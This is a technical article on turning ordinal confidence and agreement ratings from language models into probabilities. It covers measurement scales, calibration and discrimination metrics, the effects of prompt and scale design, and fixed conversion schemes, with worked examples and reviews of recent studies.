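# Converting ordinal self-report ratings into probabilities in language model systems

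## Ordinal ratings, probabilities and belief states

An ordinal rating is a choice among ordered levels, such as 1 to 5, or "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Survey researchers have collected such ratings from people since at least the 1930s, and call the short agreement scales, usually of five or seven levels, Likert scales, after the psychologist Rensis Likert. Developers now use the same scales with language models. A developer may ask a model for its stated confidence, a rating from 1 to 5 of how sure it is of an answer it has just given, or ask a user to rate how far they agree with a statement. The software then often treats the rating as a probability. For example, it may convert a 4 to 0.75, then store that number as the system's belief, generate later text to match it, or use it to decide whether to answer at all.

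The rule that turns the 4 into 0.75 is a conversion. Every conversion adds information that the rating did not contain.

### Order without distance

Most accounts of what a rating contains go back to *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist Stevens (1946). The paper classifies scales by the relabellings that preserve their information. An ordinal scale allows any relabelling that keeps the order. One of the paper's examples is the hardness of minerals, where a higher number means only that the mineral is harder. Replacing the levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 loses no information, because the original numbers recorded only the order of the levels. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, also fixes the distances, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. It allows only relabellings that multiply by a positive constant and add a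 constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Relabelling an ordinal scale can change which model has the higher mean rating. Suppose model A rates two answers 3 and 3, and model B rates them 1 and 4. Model A has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5, but under the relabelling above, model B does, 5 against 3. Stevens thought that means of ordinal data often led to useful results and saw no point in banning them, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same criticism of leaderboards that average the scores models give to each other's work. The resulting ranking reversals are systematic, so collecting more scores does not remove them.

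Probability scales are stricter still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* lists them as "absolute" scales, which allow no relabelling, so a change of units cannot turn 0.7 into 0.8. Even if someone proved that the steps of a 1-to-5 scale were equal, a conversion would still need the probabilities at the bottom and top of the scale. Equal steps could run from 0 to 1 or from 0.5 to 0.9.

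The best evidence on how uneven the steps between rating levels are in practice comes from people rating their own wellbeing. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, reproduced 73 economics papers with more than 28,000 estimated effects. About 60% of the results can change sign if any order-preserving relabelling is allowed, but the share falls to about 25% if the relabellings must be about as uneven as people's real use of the scales. In their own experiments, many respondents spaced the levels evenly or nearly so, and very uneven use was rare. Even spacing is therefore a reasonable starting guess for human satisfaction scores. These findings are weak evidence for even spacing in a model's confidence ratings, which measure a different quantity and come from a different kind of rater.

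Sometimes even the order of the levels is doubtful. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments on ten survey items about hatefulness, nine of which had five levels. For each pair of neighbouring levels, they then estimated the threshold at which a rater is equally likely to choose either. These thresholds should rise from level to level, and they did for four items, including sentiment and respect. The thresholds for the items on dehumanisation, violence and genocide had no overall order. When two neighbouring thresholds are out of order, the level between them is never the most likely choice. The models still agreed well with one another on the violence item, so agreement among raters does not prove that the levels work as an ordered scale.

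### Naming the event

A rating can report quite different things, and the same five boxes serve for all of them:

- Confidence that an answer is correct: "How sure are you that the capital of Australia is Canberra?"
- Agreement with a statement: "How far do you agree that cities should charge drivers for road use?"
- Strength of a feeling: "How satisfied are you with this product?"

Only a proposition that somebody could check can have a calibrated probability. For the question about Canberra, the proposition is that the answer is correct, but a satisfaction rating has no corresponding proposition to check. A company could use satisfaction ratings to estimate the chance that a customer renews a subscription, though that is the probability of a different event, and estimating it requires renewal records.

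Agreement ratings are especially awkward to convert into probabilities because people use them for both opinions and facts. *Acceptance of evolution by high school students* argues that graded agreement suits a statement such as "There is strong, reliable evidence to support the theory of evolution", where attitudes come in degrees. The statement that the Earth is at least 4 billion years old calls for a true-or-false judgment. A 4 out of 5 on that item might mean "80% sure" or "yes, though I'd word it differently", and the rating alone doesn't show which.

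Agreement also differs from confidence. Double, Pinkus and colleagues (2026), in *Rating our certainty*, ran three experiments with 200 people each. Participants used a 21-point scale to rate how much they liked paintings, how far they agreed with general claims about social life, or when an artist had finished a painting. About half of them also rated their confidence in each response from 0 to 100. In all three experiments, confidence was higher at both ends of the scale than in the middle. A developer who stores "strongly disagree" as low confidence therefore misreads the person, who is probably very confident that the claim is false. Average confidence was about 90 for liking, 81 for agreement and 49 for the dates, which was the only task with a right answer.

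A scale from 0 to 100 does not remove the ambiguity. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) uses one to measure a model's degree of agreement, with 0 for full agreement with one statement, 100 for full agreement with its opposite and 50 for neutrality. A 70 on this scale marks a position between two views, not a probability. Confidence in a forecast is different from both. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, a survey built on short case descriptions, respondents put the probability in one case at about 15 out of 100 on average, and their confidence in that judgment at about 89. A system that stored the 89 as the probability of the event would greatly overstate the respondents' estimate.

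When a model rates its own answers, the event is usually "this answer is correct", and someone must define what counts as correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that the standard calibration measures need only a confidence score and a judgment of correctness for each answer. Correctness is easy to judge for short factual questions, mathematics and code with tests. For free-form writing, where many answers are acceptable, researchers have not agreed on how to judge it.

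### Calibration and discrimination

Once the event is defined and the outcomes are known, ratings can be assessed for two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Stated probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) formally define calibration for a model's own answers: for every p, a share p of the answers to which the model gives probability p are correct. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, not of any single answer. Discrimination is how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the numbers assigned to the levels.

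In an invented example, a model answers 200 questions and rates its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The "read as" column shows the simplest conversion, which spaces the levels evenly from 0 to 1.

| Rating | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Read as | Gap | Answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 25 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 1.50 |
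| 4 | 60 | 39 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 90 | 76 | 0.844 | 1 | 0.156 | 14.00 |
| All | 200 | 138 | 0.69 | | | 26.75 |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, weighted by group size:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here that gives 26.75 ÷ 200, or about 0.134. The converted ratings are too low at levels 1 to 3 and too high at levels 4 and 5, and level 5 accounts for just over half of the total. The groups are obvious with five levels, but on a 0-to-100 scale the analyst has to choose them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the result depends on that choice, which papers rarely justify. Definitions of ECE also vary. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, squared each gap before averaging, so their ECE figures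 are not comparable with 0.134.

The **Brier score** is the mean of (p − y)² over all answers, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If a model's "medium" confidence stands for 0.5 and the answer is right, its squared error is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. For the 200 answers, the Brier score is about 0.207.

**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet in which you draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of bets you win, with ties counting as half a win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 138 correct and 62 incorrect answers, which make 8,556 pairs. The correct answer has the higher rating in 4,967 pairs,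 and the 2,112 ties add 1,056, so AUROC is (4,967 + 1,056) ÷ 8,556, or about 0.704.

That last calculation did not use the "read as" column. Any order-preserving relabelling leaves AUROC at 0.704, while ECE and the Brier score change with the numbers. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because models' stated confidence is often on the wrong scale. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment, since a good ranking does not make the numbers meaningful. This disagreement mostly does not matter for ordinal ratings, because only AUROC applies before conversion and there is no reason to omit any of the three metrics afterwards. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports all three.

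### How the two come apart

Suppose the model had given 0.69 to every answer. Its ECE would be zero, because 69% of the answers are correct, and its AUROC would be 0.5, because every pair is a tie. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses such a constant to show that calibration does not guarantee discrimination, and Tian and colleagues make the same point with a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50%. Discrimination does not guarantee calibration either. A model that gave 0.99 to all 138 right answers and 0.98 to all 62 wrong ones would have an AUROC of 1 but, taking each value as a group, an ECE of about 0.31.

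The Brier score responds to both properties, and a 1973 result by the meteorologist Allan Murphy separates them:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each level's stated probability and its share correct, so smaller is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each level's share correct and the overall share. Uncertainty depends only on how hard the questions are, and here it is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139. The score for the 200 answers is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.0205 − 0.0272 + 0.2139 = 0.2072. A constant 0.69 is perfectly calibrated, so its reliability term is zero, but its resolution is also zero. It therefore scores 0.2139, slightly worse than the badly calibrated ratings.

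Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found this pattern in models from the Qwen2.5 family. They had the models choose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and converted the labels to probabilities with an adjustment fitted to known outcomes. They compared these probabilities with how often a model gave the same answer when asked a question ten times. On 842 questions the labels had the better ECE, 0.033 against 0.068, but only half the resolution, 0.032 against 0.064, and a worse Brier score, 0.171 against 0.147. The converted labels stayed close to 28%, the overall share of correct answers. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the differences may not be the same size in stronger models. But because of how ECE is calculated, probabilities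 close to the overall share of correct answers can score well in any model, even if they barely separate right answers from wrong ones.

For anyone designing a conversion, bad discrimination is a more serious fault than bad calibration. Outcome data can fix bad calibration by providing better numbers for the rating levels, but bad discrimination remains whatever increasing set of numbers is used.

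### From question to action

In a working system the rating is one step in a chain:

1. Somebody writes a question that names a proposition and offers a set of levels.
2. A model or a person picks a level.
3. A conversion turns the level into a probability, or into a distribution over probabilities.
4. The system stores the result as its belief state, the number or distribution that stands inside it for how likely the proposition is to be true.
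5. The system acts on the belief state, for instance by hedging a sentence, or by answering only when the number clears a threshold.

An error early in the chain affects the final decision. With a threshold of 0.7, all 60 answers rated 4 pass under the evenly spaced conversion, which assigns them a probability of 0.75. Only 65% of them are correct, so a calibrated system would have withheld them.

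A belief state in this sense is a record that the system keeps, and it can hold the value 0.75 whether or not anything in the model corresponds to it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether anything does. They used three tasks, with 500 cases each: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they collected sixteen responses from a model, consisting of one numerical probability, two ratings on five-level scales and thirteen yes-or-no decisions. They then tested whether a single hidden number between 0 and 1 could account for all sixteen. In their statistical model, a rating moves up a level as the hidden number passes each of four cut points, which they estimated from the data and which need not be evenly spaced.

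For the most capable models, the hidden number inferred from some of the responses correctly ordered pairs of cases in the remaining responses roughly 80% to 95% of the time. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models were less predictable, and Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models do not necessarily hold their beliefs as probabilities. A stored probability is therefore a fair summary of a strong model's disposition on tasks like these, and a rougher one for a weak model. Because a model can be consistent but wrong, these results don't show whether the probability is calibrated.

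*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a sharper test of whether a stated probability is the belief behind an action. If a model reports 60% in many cases but acts more often in those where the event turns out to be true, its actions draw on information that the 60% leaves out, so the stated number cannot be its whole belief.

A model can also fail to act on its stated confidence even when that confidence is reliable. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers on three sets of test questions. The models' stated confidence and its calibration stayed about the same, so declining doubtful questions as the penalty rose should have been easy, but the models kept answering them.

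## How the scale and the question shape a model's rating

A confidence rating depends on the question that produced it as well as on the model. Whoever writes the prompt decides whether the model rates before or after it answers, whether it replies in words or digits, how many levels it can choose from, and what the ends of the scale mean.

### Ways of asking

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) divides the methods into single-turn and double-turn. In a single-turn method, the model gives its answer and rating in the same reply. In a double-turn method, the model answers first and then receives a second question about that answer.

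Some prompts ask for the rating before the model has answered. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that has the model rate its confidence that it can solve a maths problem and then solve it. *LLM Microscope* (2025) includes one that asks for confidence and forbids an answer. These ratings are about whether the model will answer correctly rather than whether a particular answer is correct, so they cannot reflect anything the model finds while working on the problem. They can still be useful for deciding whether to attempt a question.

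When a model rates an answer from an earlier message, its rating depends on whether the message was its own or the user's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed each option from multiple-choice questions in either the model's message or the user's, then asked six open-weight models how confident they were that the option was correct. The models gave the same option a higher rating when it was in their own message. The average difference was 0.18 when they answered in percentages and 0.27 when they chose from seven verbal levels, from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to evenly spaced numbers. The difference on the verbal scale ranged from 0.025 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.46 for Qwen3 30B. Presenting a model's answer as the user's is a simple way to reduce overconfidence, though it will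 do little for some models.

The choice between words and digits seems to matter less for discrimination. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked four models to rate the same answers on ten labelled levels and on a scale from 0 to 100. Across two sets of questions, AUROC was 0.53 to 0.65 for the labels and 0.51 to 0.68 for the numbers, so neither format discriminated well. In one case the numeric scale failed completely because Gemma 4 31B gave a rating of 100 more than 98% of the time, but its ratings on the labelled scale still varied enough to analyse.

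Labels can also clarify what a level means. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), ten levels run from "No chance" to "Almost certain" and each covers a tenth of the probability range, so the scale itself specifies the conversion. A number alone is more ambiguous. The prompt in *LLM Microscope* defines 0 as "complete uncertainty", but a completely uncertain model choosing among four options still has a 25% chance of being right. Converting that 0 to a probability of 0 would therefore be a mistake, whereas "No chance" does mean a probability near 0.

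Small changes in wording may have little effect on a model's ratings. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two phrasings of a request for confidence between 0 and 1, using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 questions, and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the two sets of ratings. But a correlation is unaffected by an overall shift up or down, so this is better evidence for a stable ranking of the questions than for stable ratings.

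### Clustering on round numbers

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, varied the scale's numerical range and kept the rest of the prompt fixed. The model answered a question and then gave its confidence as an integer, with the lowest number labelled "no confidence at all" and the highest "absolute certainty". Six main models answered 1,000 questions from MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), 1,319 from GSM8K (maths word problems) and 817 from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

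On the usual 0–100 scale, the models used very few of the available numbers:

| Model | Most common rating | Share of replies | Share of top three ratings | Distinct ratings used | Correct when giving the most common rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 79% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 79% |
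| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 71% |

Three values make up 78.2% to 92.1% of each model's replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. Every model's most common rating was too high. When Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100, it was right 79% of the time, barely above its overall accuracy of 78%, so that rating provides almost no information about whether a particular answer is correct.

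Dai and Wang used unusual ranges to test whether models adapt to the scale they are given. On a scale from 3 to 38, 7 of the 36 permitted numbers (19%) are multiples of five, but multiples of five made up 58% to 68% of the replies. The share of replies that fell outside the range by more than 5% of its width ran from 8.6% for GPT-5.2 to 21.2% for Qwen3-30B. Software that rescales ratings without checking them will turn a 50 on this scale into an invalid probability of 1.34.

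Raising the lower end of the scale had a similar result. With a range of 60 to 100, where 60 means no confidence at all, the models did not spread their ratings across the new range. The central 90% of Qwen3-30B's replies covered just 3.1% of it. A habitual answer of 95 therefore rescales to 0.95 on the 0–100 scale but 0.875 on the 60–100 scale.

Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to how often round numbers occur in training text. In two open-weight models, they looked at the five most probable tokens where the model writes its rating. On the 0–100 scale, 92% to 94% of the probability was on multiples of five, compared with 67% to 70% on a 0–20 scale. This is consistent with their explanation but also with others, since it mostly shows that the clustering is already present in the token probabilities.

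### The case for a 0–20 scale

Dai and Wang also compared five scales that start at 0, adding a seventh model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On their main measures, which they call meta-d′ and the M-ratio, 0–20 was the best scale for every model and 0–5 the worst. The first three columns below give the scales and the averages over the seven models. The last two list the ratings that count as high confidence under each of the paper's two cutoffs. Dai and Wang apply these cutoffs after rescaling every rating to run from 0 to 1.

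| Scale | "Meta-d′" | "M-ratio" | Ratings above 0.9 | Ratings above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.34 | 0.70 | 5 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 1.45 | 0.77 | 10 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 1.59 | 0.82 | 19–20 | 20 |
| 0–50 | 1.49 | 0.77 | 46–50 | 48–50 |
| 0–100 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 91–100 | 96–100 |

The advantage of the 0–20 scale over the 0–100 scale stayed the same size when Dai and Wang changed the sampling temperature for two models. It also remained under two changes to GPT-5.2's prompt, one of which reversed the meaning of the endpoints.

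The spacing of the levels partly explains this result. A 0–20 scale has one level for every multiple of five between 0 and 100, so a model that nearly always replies in multiples of five loses very little by switching to it. On a 0–5 scale the levels are 20 points apart, so 85, 90 and 95 fall between levels. GPT-5.2 also varied its ratings more on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale. On MMLU, the entropy of its ratings, a measure of their spread, rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits, which is like going from even use of about three values to even use of about seven.

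More varied ratings are only useful if the variation tracks correctness, though, and for that the paper relies on its two main measures.

### What meta-d′ and the M-ratio measure

Meta-d′, a measure from experimental psychology, addresses a problem with AUROC for confidence. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) explains that this AUROC depends on both how well people judge themselves and how well they do the task. Someone who guesses at random between two options on every question will get about half the questions right by luck and cannot know which half.

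The standard calculation needs a task with two alternatives. In *Manipulation of working memory contents selectively impairs metacognitive sensitivity*, for example, people reported whether a striped pattern was on the left or the right and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The analysis goes like this:

1. Compute d′ ("d-prime"), which measures performance on the task itself. It is z(share of "right" replies when the pattern is on the right) − z(share of "right" replies when it is on the left), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve.
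2. Count how often each confidence level occurs for each combination of pattern position and reply.
3. Find the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce those confidence ratings. An ideal observer bases its confidence on all the evidence behind its reply. This value is meta-d′.
4. Divide meta-d′ by d′ to get the M-ratio. A value of 1 means that the ratings use all the evidence available for the decision, and 0.7 means that 30% of it is lost.

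Dai and Wang cite this work but use different formulas. Their d′ is z(share of correct answers rated above a cutoff) − z(share of wrong answers rated above that cutoff). Their meta-d′ is the same expression with a cutoff of 0.9 or 0.95. Both numbers therefore come from the confidence ratings, and neither measures performance on the task.

The 200 invented answers from the earlier calibration example, 138 right and 62 wrong, illustrate the problem. If only a rating of 5 counts as high confidence, 55.1% of the right answers and 22.6% of the wrong ones qualify, and the formula gives 0.88. If 4 also counts, the shares are 83.3% and 56.5%, and the formula gives 0.81. An "M-ratio" computed from these values doesn't measure how efficiently the model uses its evidence. It is exactly 1 if both quantities use the same cutoff, whatever the ratings are, and 0.91 or 1.09 if they use different cutoffs,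 depending on which value is the numerator.

The published figures have the same weakness. Dividing each model's "meta-d′" on the 0–100 scale by its "M-ratio" gives a d′ of 1.9 to 2.0 for all six main models, even though their accuracy ranges from 68% to 81%. A real measure of task performance should be higher for the more accurate models. The "M-ratio" is about half the "meta-d′" for every model, so it adds almost no information to it.

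Better arithmetic alone would not fix this. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) dropped the M-ratio from a revised version of his study because open questions involve no choice between two alternatives. He explains that if correctness stands in for that choice, the ratio stays near 1 by construction. Neither GSM8K, which has open answers, nor the MMLU questions, which have four options, offer a choice between two alternatives.

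Servajean and Servajean (2026) report a standard application in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 at least 10,000 trials on each of three two-way tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence came from speech or writing. The models rated their confidence on a five-point scale, and every M-ratio was below 1. The study did not compare scales, so it cannot settle whether 0–20 is better. It does show that a short scale doesn't guarantee varied ratings, since in one case Mistral-Medium used essentially two of the five levels. The M-ratio is criticized even in psychology, but *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* found no alternative that clearly outperforms it.

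### What is left of the advantage

Dai and Wang's "meta-d′" measures how far high ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Fleming and Lau call this measure type 2 d′ and consider it problematic because it assumes that confidence follows normal curves of equal spread for right and wrong answers, which is generally false. As a result, it can change when a person simply gives more high ratings overall, and changing the scale could easily lead a model to do that.

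The fixed cuts also make the scales harder to compare. A reply of 95 becomes 0.95 on the 0–100 scale, which clears the 0.9 cut, but only 0.875 on the 60–100 scale, which does not. GPT-5.2's meta-d′ dropped from 1.84 to 1.38 between those two scales, and some of that drop may come from the position of the cut rather than from worse ratings.

AUROC would have avoided both problems, because it needs no cut and no assumption about the curves. It would not have needed a correction for difficulty either, since each model's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point between scales. Dai and Wang report AUROC only for the 0–100 scale, and their figures for that scale are inconsistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68.4% of its answers a 100, and 21% of those were wrong, so roughly 60% to 65% of its wrong answers received the highest possible rating. A right answer can at best tie with those, so AUROC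 cannot be much above 0.7, but the paper reports 0.79. At least one of the published numbers must be wrong, which is a reason to treat small differences in the paper's other results with caution. The clustering is better supported, since Kumaran found an even more extreme case.

Calibration also appears to favour 0–20. ECE was lowest on that scale for all six models, for example 0.05 against 0.08 on 0–100 for GPT-5.2. But this advantage depends heavily on how the analyst groups the answers. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, it fell from 0.028 with ten groups of equal width to 0.003 with ten groups containing equal numbers of answers. The same change in grouping reduced LLaMA-4-Maverick's advantage from 0.033 to 0.003.

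The evidence that 0–20 beats 0–100 is weak, and any benefit is probably small. The warning against 0–5 is more believable because the measured gap is larger and easy to explain. Most of these models' ratings fall between 80 and 100 on the 0–100 scale, a range that a 0–5 scale covers with only two levels. Switching from 0–100 to 0–20 is easy, so a developer who has some questions with known answers can try both scales and compare AUROC.

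### Why graders can agree best on 0–5

Another comparison of scales seems to show the opposite. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and twelve graduate students score the same 150 text items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They compared the models' average scores with the students' using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls if one set is consistently higher. Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale (0.853), followed by 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805).

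This does not contradict the poor result for 0–5 in Dai and Wang, because the two studies measure different things. A grading model does well when it gives the same scores as people. If the students and the model both give a fluent but false answer a 4, they agree perfectly even though both missed the error. A model rating its own answers has to separate the right ones from the wrong ones, which it can do even if its ratings don't match the scores people would give.

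The scales also differ. Li and colleagues allowed fractions, so a grader could give 3.5 or 4.25 on their 0–5 scale. Dai and Wang required whole numbers, which left six levels. The grading study therefore tests the effect of the numerical range, but not the effect of the number of levels.

The 0–5 scale gave the best agreement on four of the six benchmarks, so it is not the best choice for every grading task. Agreement was higher with 0–100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing (0.928 against 0.905) and with 0–10 for open-ended conversation (0.570 against 0.517). With 150 items, the overall difference between 0.853 and 0.840 is too small to be strong evidence that one scale is better.

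The models' judgments also varied with the scale, which matters for anyone converting ratings. Li and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 and checked how well they matched across the three scales. The average intraclass correlation (ICC) was about 0.94 or higher for sentence similarity and toxicity, but 0.74 for open-ended conversation, where Mistral-7B's was only 0.48. On subjective tasks, then, a 4 out of 5 and an 80 out of 100 from the same model are not interchangeable.

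### Comparing stated confidence with token probabilities

Developers who can see a model's token probabilities can compute from them how probable its answer was, and use that as the confidence score instead of asking for a rating. Findings differ on which method works better. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that the result can depend on the text that comes before the answer when the token probabilities are read.

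Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, giving 20 combinations. Each model gave a short guess and a probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the guess, the stated probability and the judgment of correctness fixed, and computed a token score for the guess in different contexts. The token score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the guess's tokens, so longer guesses are not penalised.

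In the "bare" context, the model saw only the question before the answer. In another, it saw the full prompt that had originally produced the guess and the stated confidence. Averages over the 20 combinations were:

| Measure | Stated confidence | Token score, bare question | Token score, original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.308 |

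For the same answers, stated confidence appears to discriminate better than the token score with the bare question, but worse with the original prompt. Changing the context moved the AUROC gap between the two methods by 0.189 on average, more than the gap's average size of 0.145 in the bare context. The ECE gap moved by 0.287, against an average size of 0.304. The token score's average ECE looks the same in both contexts only because large changes in opposite directions offset each other. The mean token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732, going from mostly too low to always too high, and which was worse depended on the model's accuracy. The better method switched in 8 of the 20 combinations under each metric, counting only cases where the confidence intervals clearly supported one method in each context.

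Most of the shift came from the instructions in the prompt. Asking for a short guess and nothing else, with no mention of confidence, moved the average AUROC gap from 0.153 in favour of stated confidence to 0.019 in favour of the token score. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the model's reply changed the gap by only 0.019. The shift was at least as large on average in four bigger models, up to 72 billion parameters, and about as large when the model stated its confidence from 0 to 100. When models chose among lettered options, the shift was much smaller for most of them, and the method with the better AUROC never changed.

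The rule for marking answers also affects the ECE gap. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer changed the gap by 0.181 in the bare context but by only 0.005 in the original prompt. Kim and Kang therefore recommend that researchers publish the full prompt, the marking rule and the method of combining token probabilities, and report AUROC alongside ECE. For a working system, they advise reading the token score in the prompt that produced the answer and setting any threshold for that prompt, because a threshold chosen for scores around 0.15 won't work for scores around 0.73.

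The wording of an answer can affect a model's stated confidence more than whether the answer is correct. Kim and Kang replaced the model's guess with different answers and let it write only the probability. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions whose answers have several accepted spellings, the main reference form of a correct answer received 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative. The difference between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one was 0.056, and in 46% of pairs the two got the same rating. Where a model had been wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, although the prompt did not indicate where either came from. This resembles the preference that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, but authorship may not be the cause, because a model that produced a wrong answer once is likely to treat it as plausible again.

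## Fixed conversions from rating to probability

Developers often have ratings but no record of which answers were right. Three kinds of conversion work without such a record. Equal spacing places the levels at even steps from 0 to 1. A phrase table gives each verbal level a number taken from a survey of people. A rank conversion compares each rating with the other ratings in a dataset. All three depend on assumptions about what the ratings mean, because they aren't fitted to right and wrong answers.

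### Equal spacing

For a rating r on a scale with K levels, equal spacing gives:

p = (r − 1) ÷ (K − 1)

A linear formula converts the levels of a five-point rating scale to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. It assumes that the steps are equal, that the bottom level means "never" and the top level "always", and that the scale measures how likely something is.

*UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python package from the American healthcare company CVS Health for detecting false answers from language models. In one of its methods, a language model acting as a judge rates an answer without seeing the correct one, and the package converts each rating to a fixed score. CVS Health's *Likert Scale Judge* lists the five ratings and their scores: "completely incorrect" (0), "mostly incorrect" (0.25), "partially correct" (0.5), "mostly correct" (0.75) and "completely correct" (1).

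These labels describe how much of an answer is right, not how likely the whole answer is to be right. Suppose a question asks which two people proposed the double-helix structure of DNA in 1953, and the answer is James Watson and Linus Pauling. A well-informed judge would be sure that this is partially correct, because Watson is right and Pauling is wrong. The probability that the whole answer is correct is therefore 0, but the conversion gives 0.5.

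CVS Health's *Ternary Judge (True/False/Uncertain)* describes the package's default template, which has three levels and also uses 0.5 as the score for "uncertain". If a system stores only the score, it cannot distinguish an answer that is definitely half wrong from one that the judge could not assess.

A score of 0.5 for "partially correct" would make sense if the event were "a randomly chosen claim in this answer is correct". But a system that must show or withhold the whole answer usually needs the probability that all of it is correct.

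CVS Health's *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* states only that higher scores mean a lower likelihood of errors. The five levels may well be ordered this way, but a developer would be mistaken to assume that answers scored 0.75 are right three times out of four.

Averaging relies more on the spacing between levels. The package can combine several judges and report their average, minimum and median score. The average is 0.5 if two judges both choose "partially correct", or if one chooses "completely correct" and the other "completely incorrect", though in the second case the minimum is 0. When all the judges use the same scale, the minimum depends only on the order of the levels, so it is safer than the average if the steps might be uneven.

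The end levels cause a different problem, because no finite amount of evidence can change a probability of 0 or 1. If a system stores 0.75, the odds are 3 to 1. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the answer is wrong as if it is right divides those odds by ten under Bayes' rule, and the probability falls to about 0.23. A stored probability of 1 has infinite odds, so the same evidence leaves it at 1. A top rating also passes every threshold, however often the rater is wrong when giving it.

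A simple repair is to treat each level as an equal slice of the range from 0 to 1 and use the middle of the slice:

p = (r − 0.5) ÷ K

Five levels then become 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. This removes the false certainty, but the new end values are still guesses. They also depend on the number of levels, since the top of a seven-level scale becomes about 0.93.

### Phrase tables

When the levels have verbal labels, a developer can look up what probability people attach to each label. In 2023, Tian and colleagues had five language models answer questions and choose a phrase for each answer from a list that ran from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". They then converted each phrase to a probability using a social media survey of 123 people.

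Converting phrases to probabilities with a fixed table worked about as well as asking the models for a probability directly. Across five models and three sets of questions, the table had the lower expected calibration error in 8 of 15 comparisons. Probabilities fitted to each phrase's actual accuracy usually did better, but fitting them requires known outcomes.

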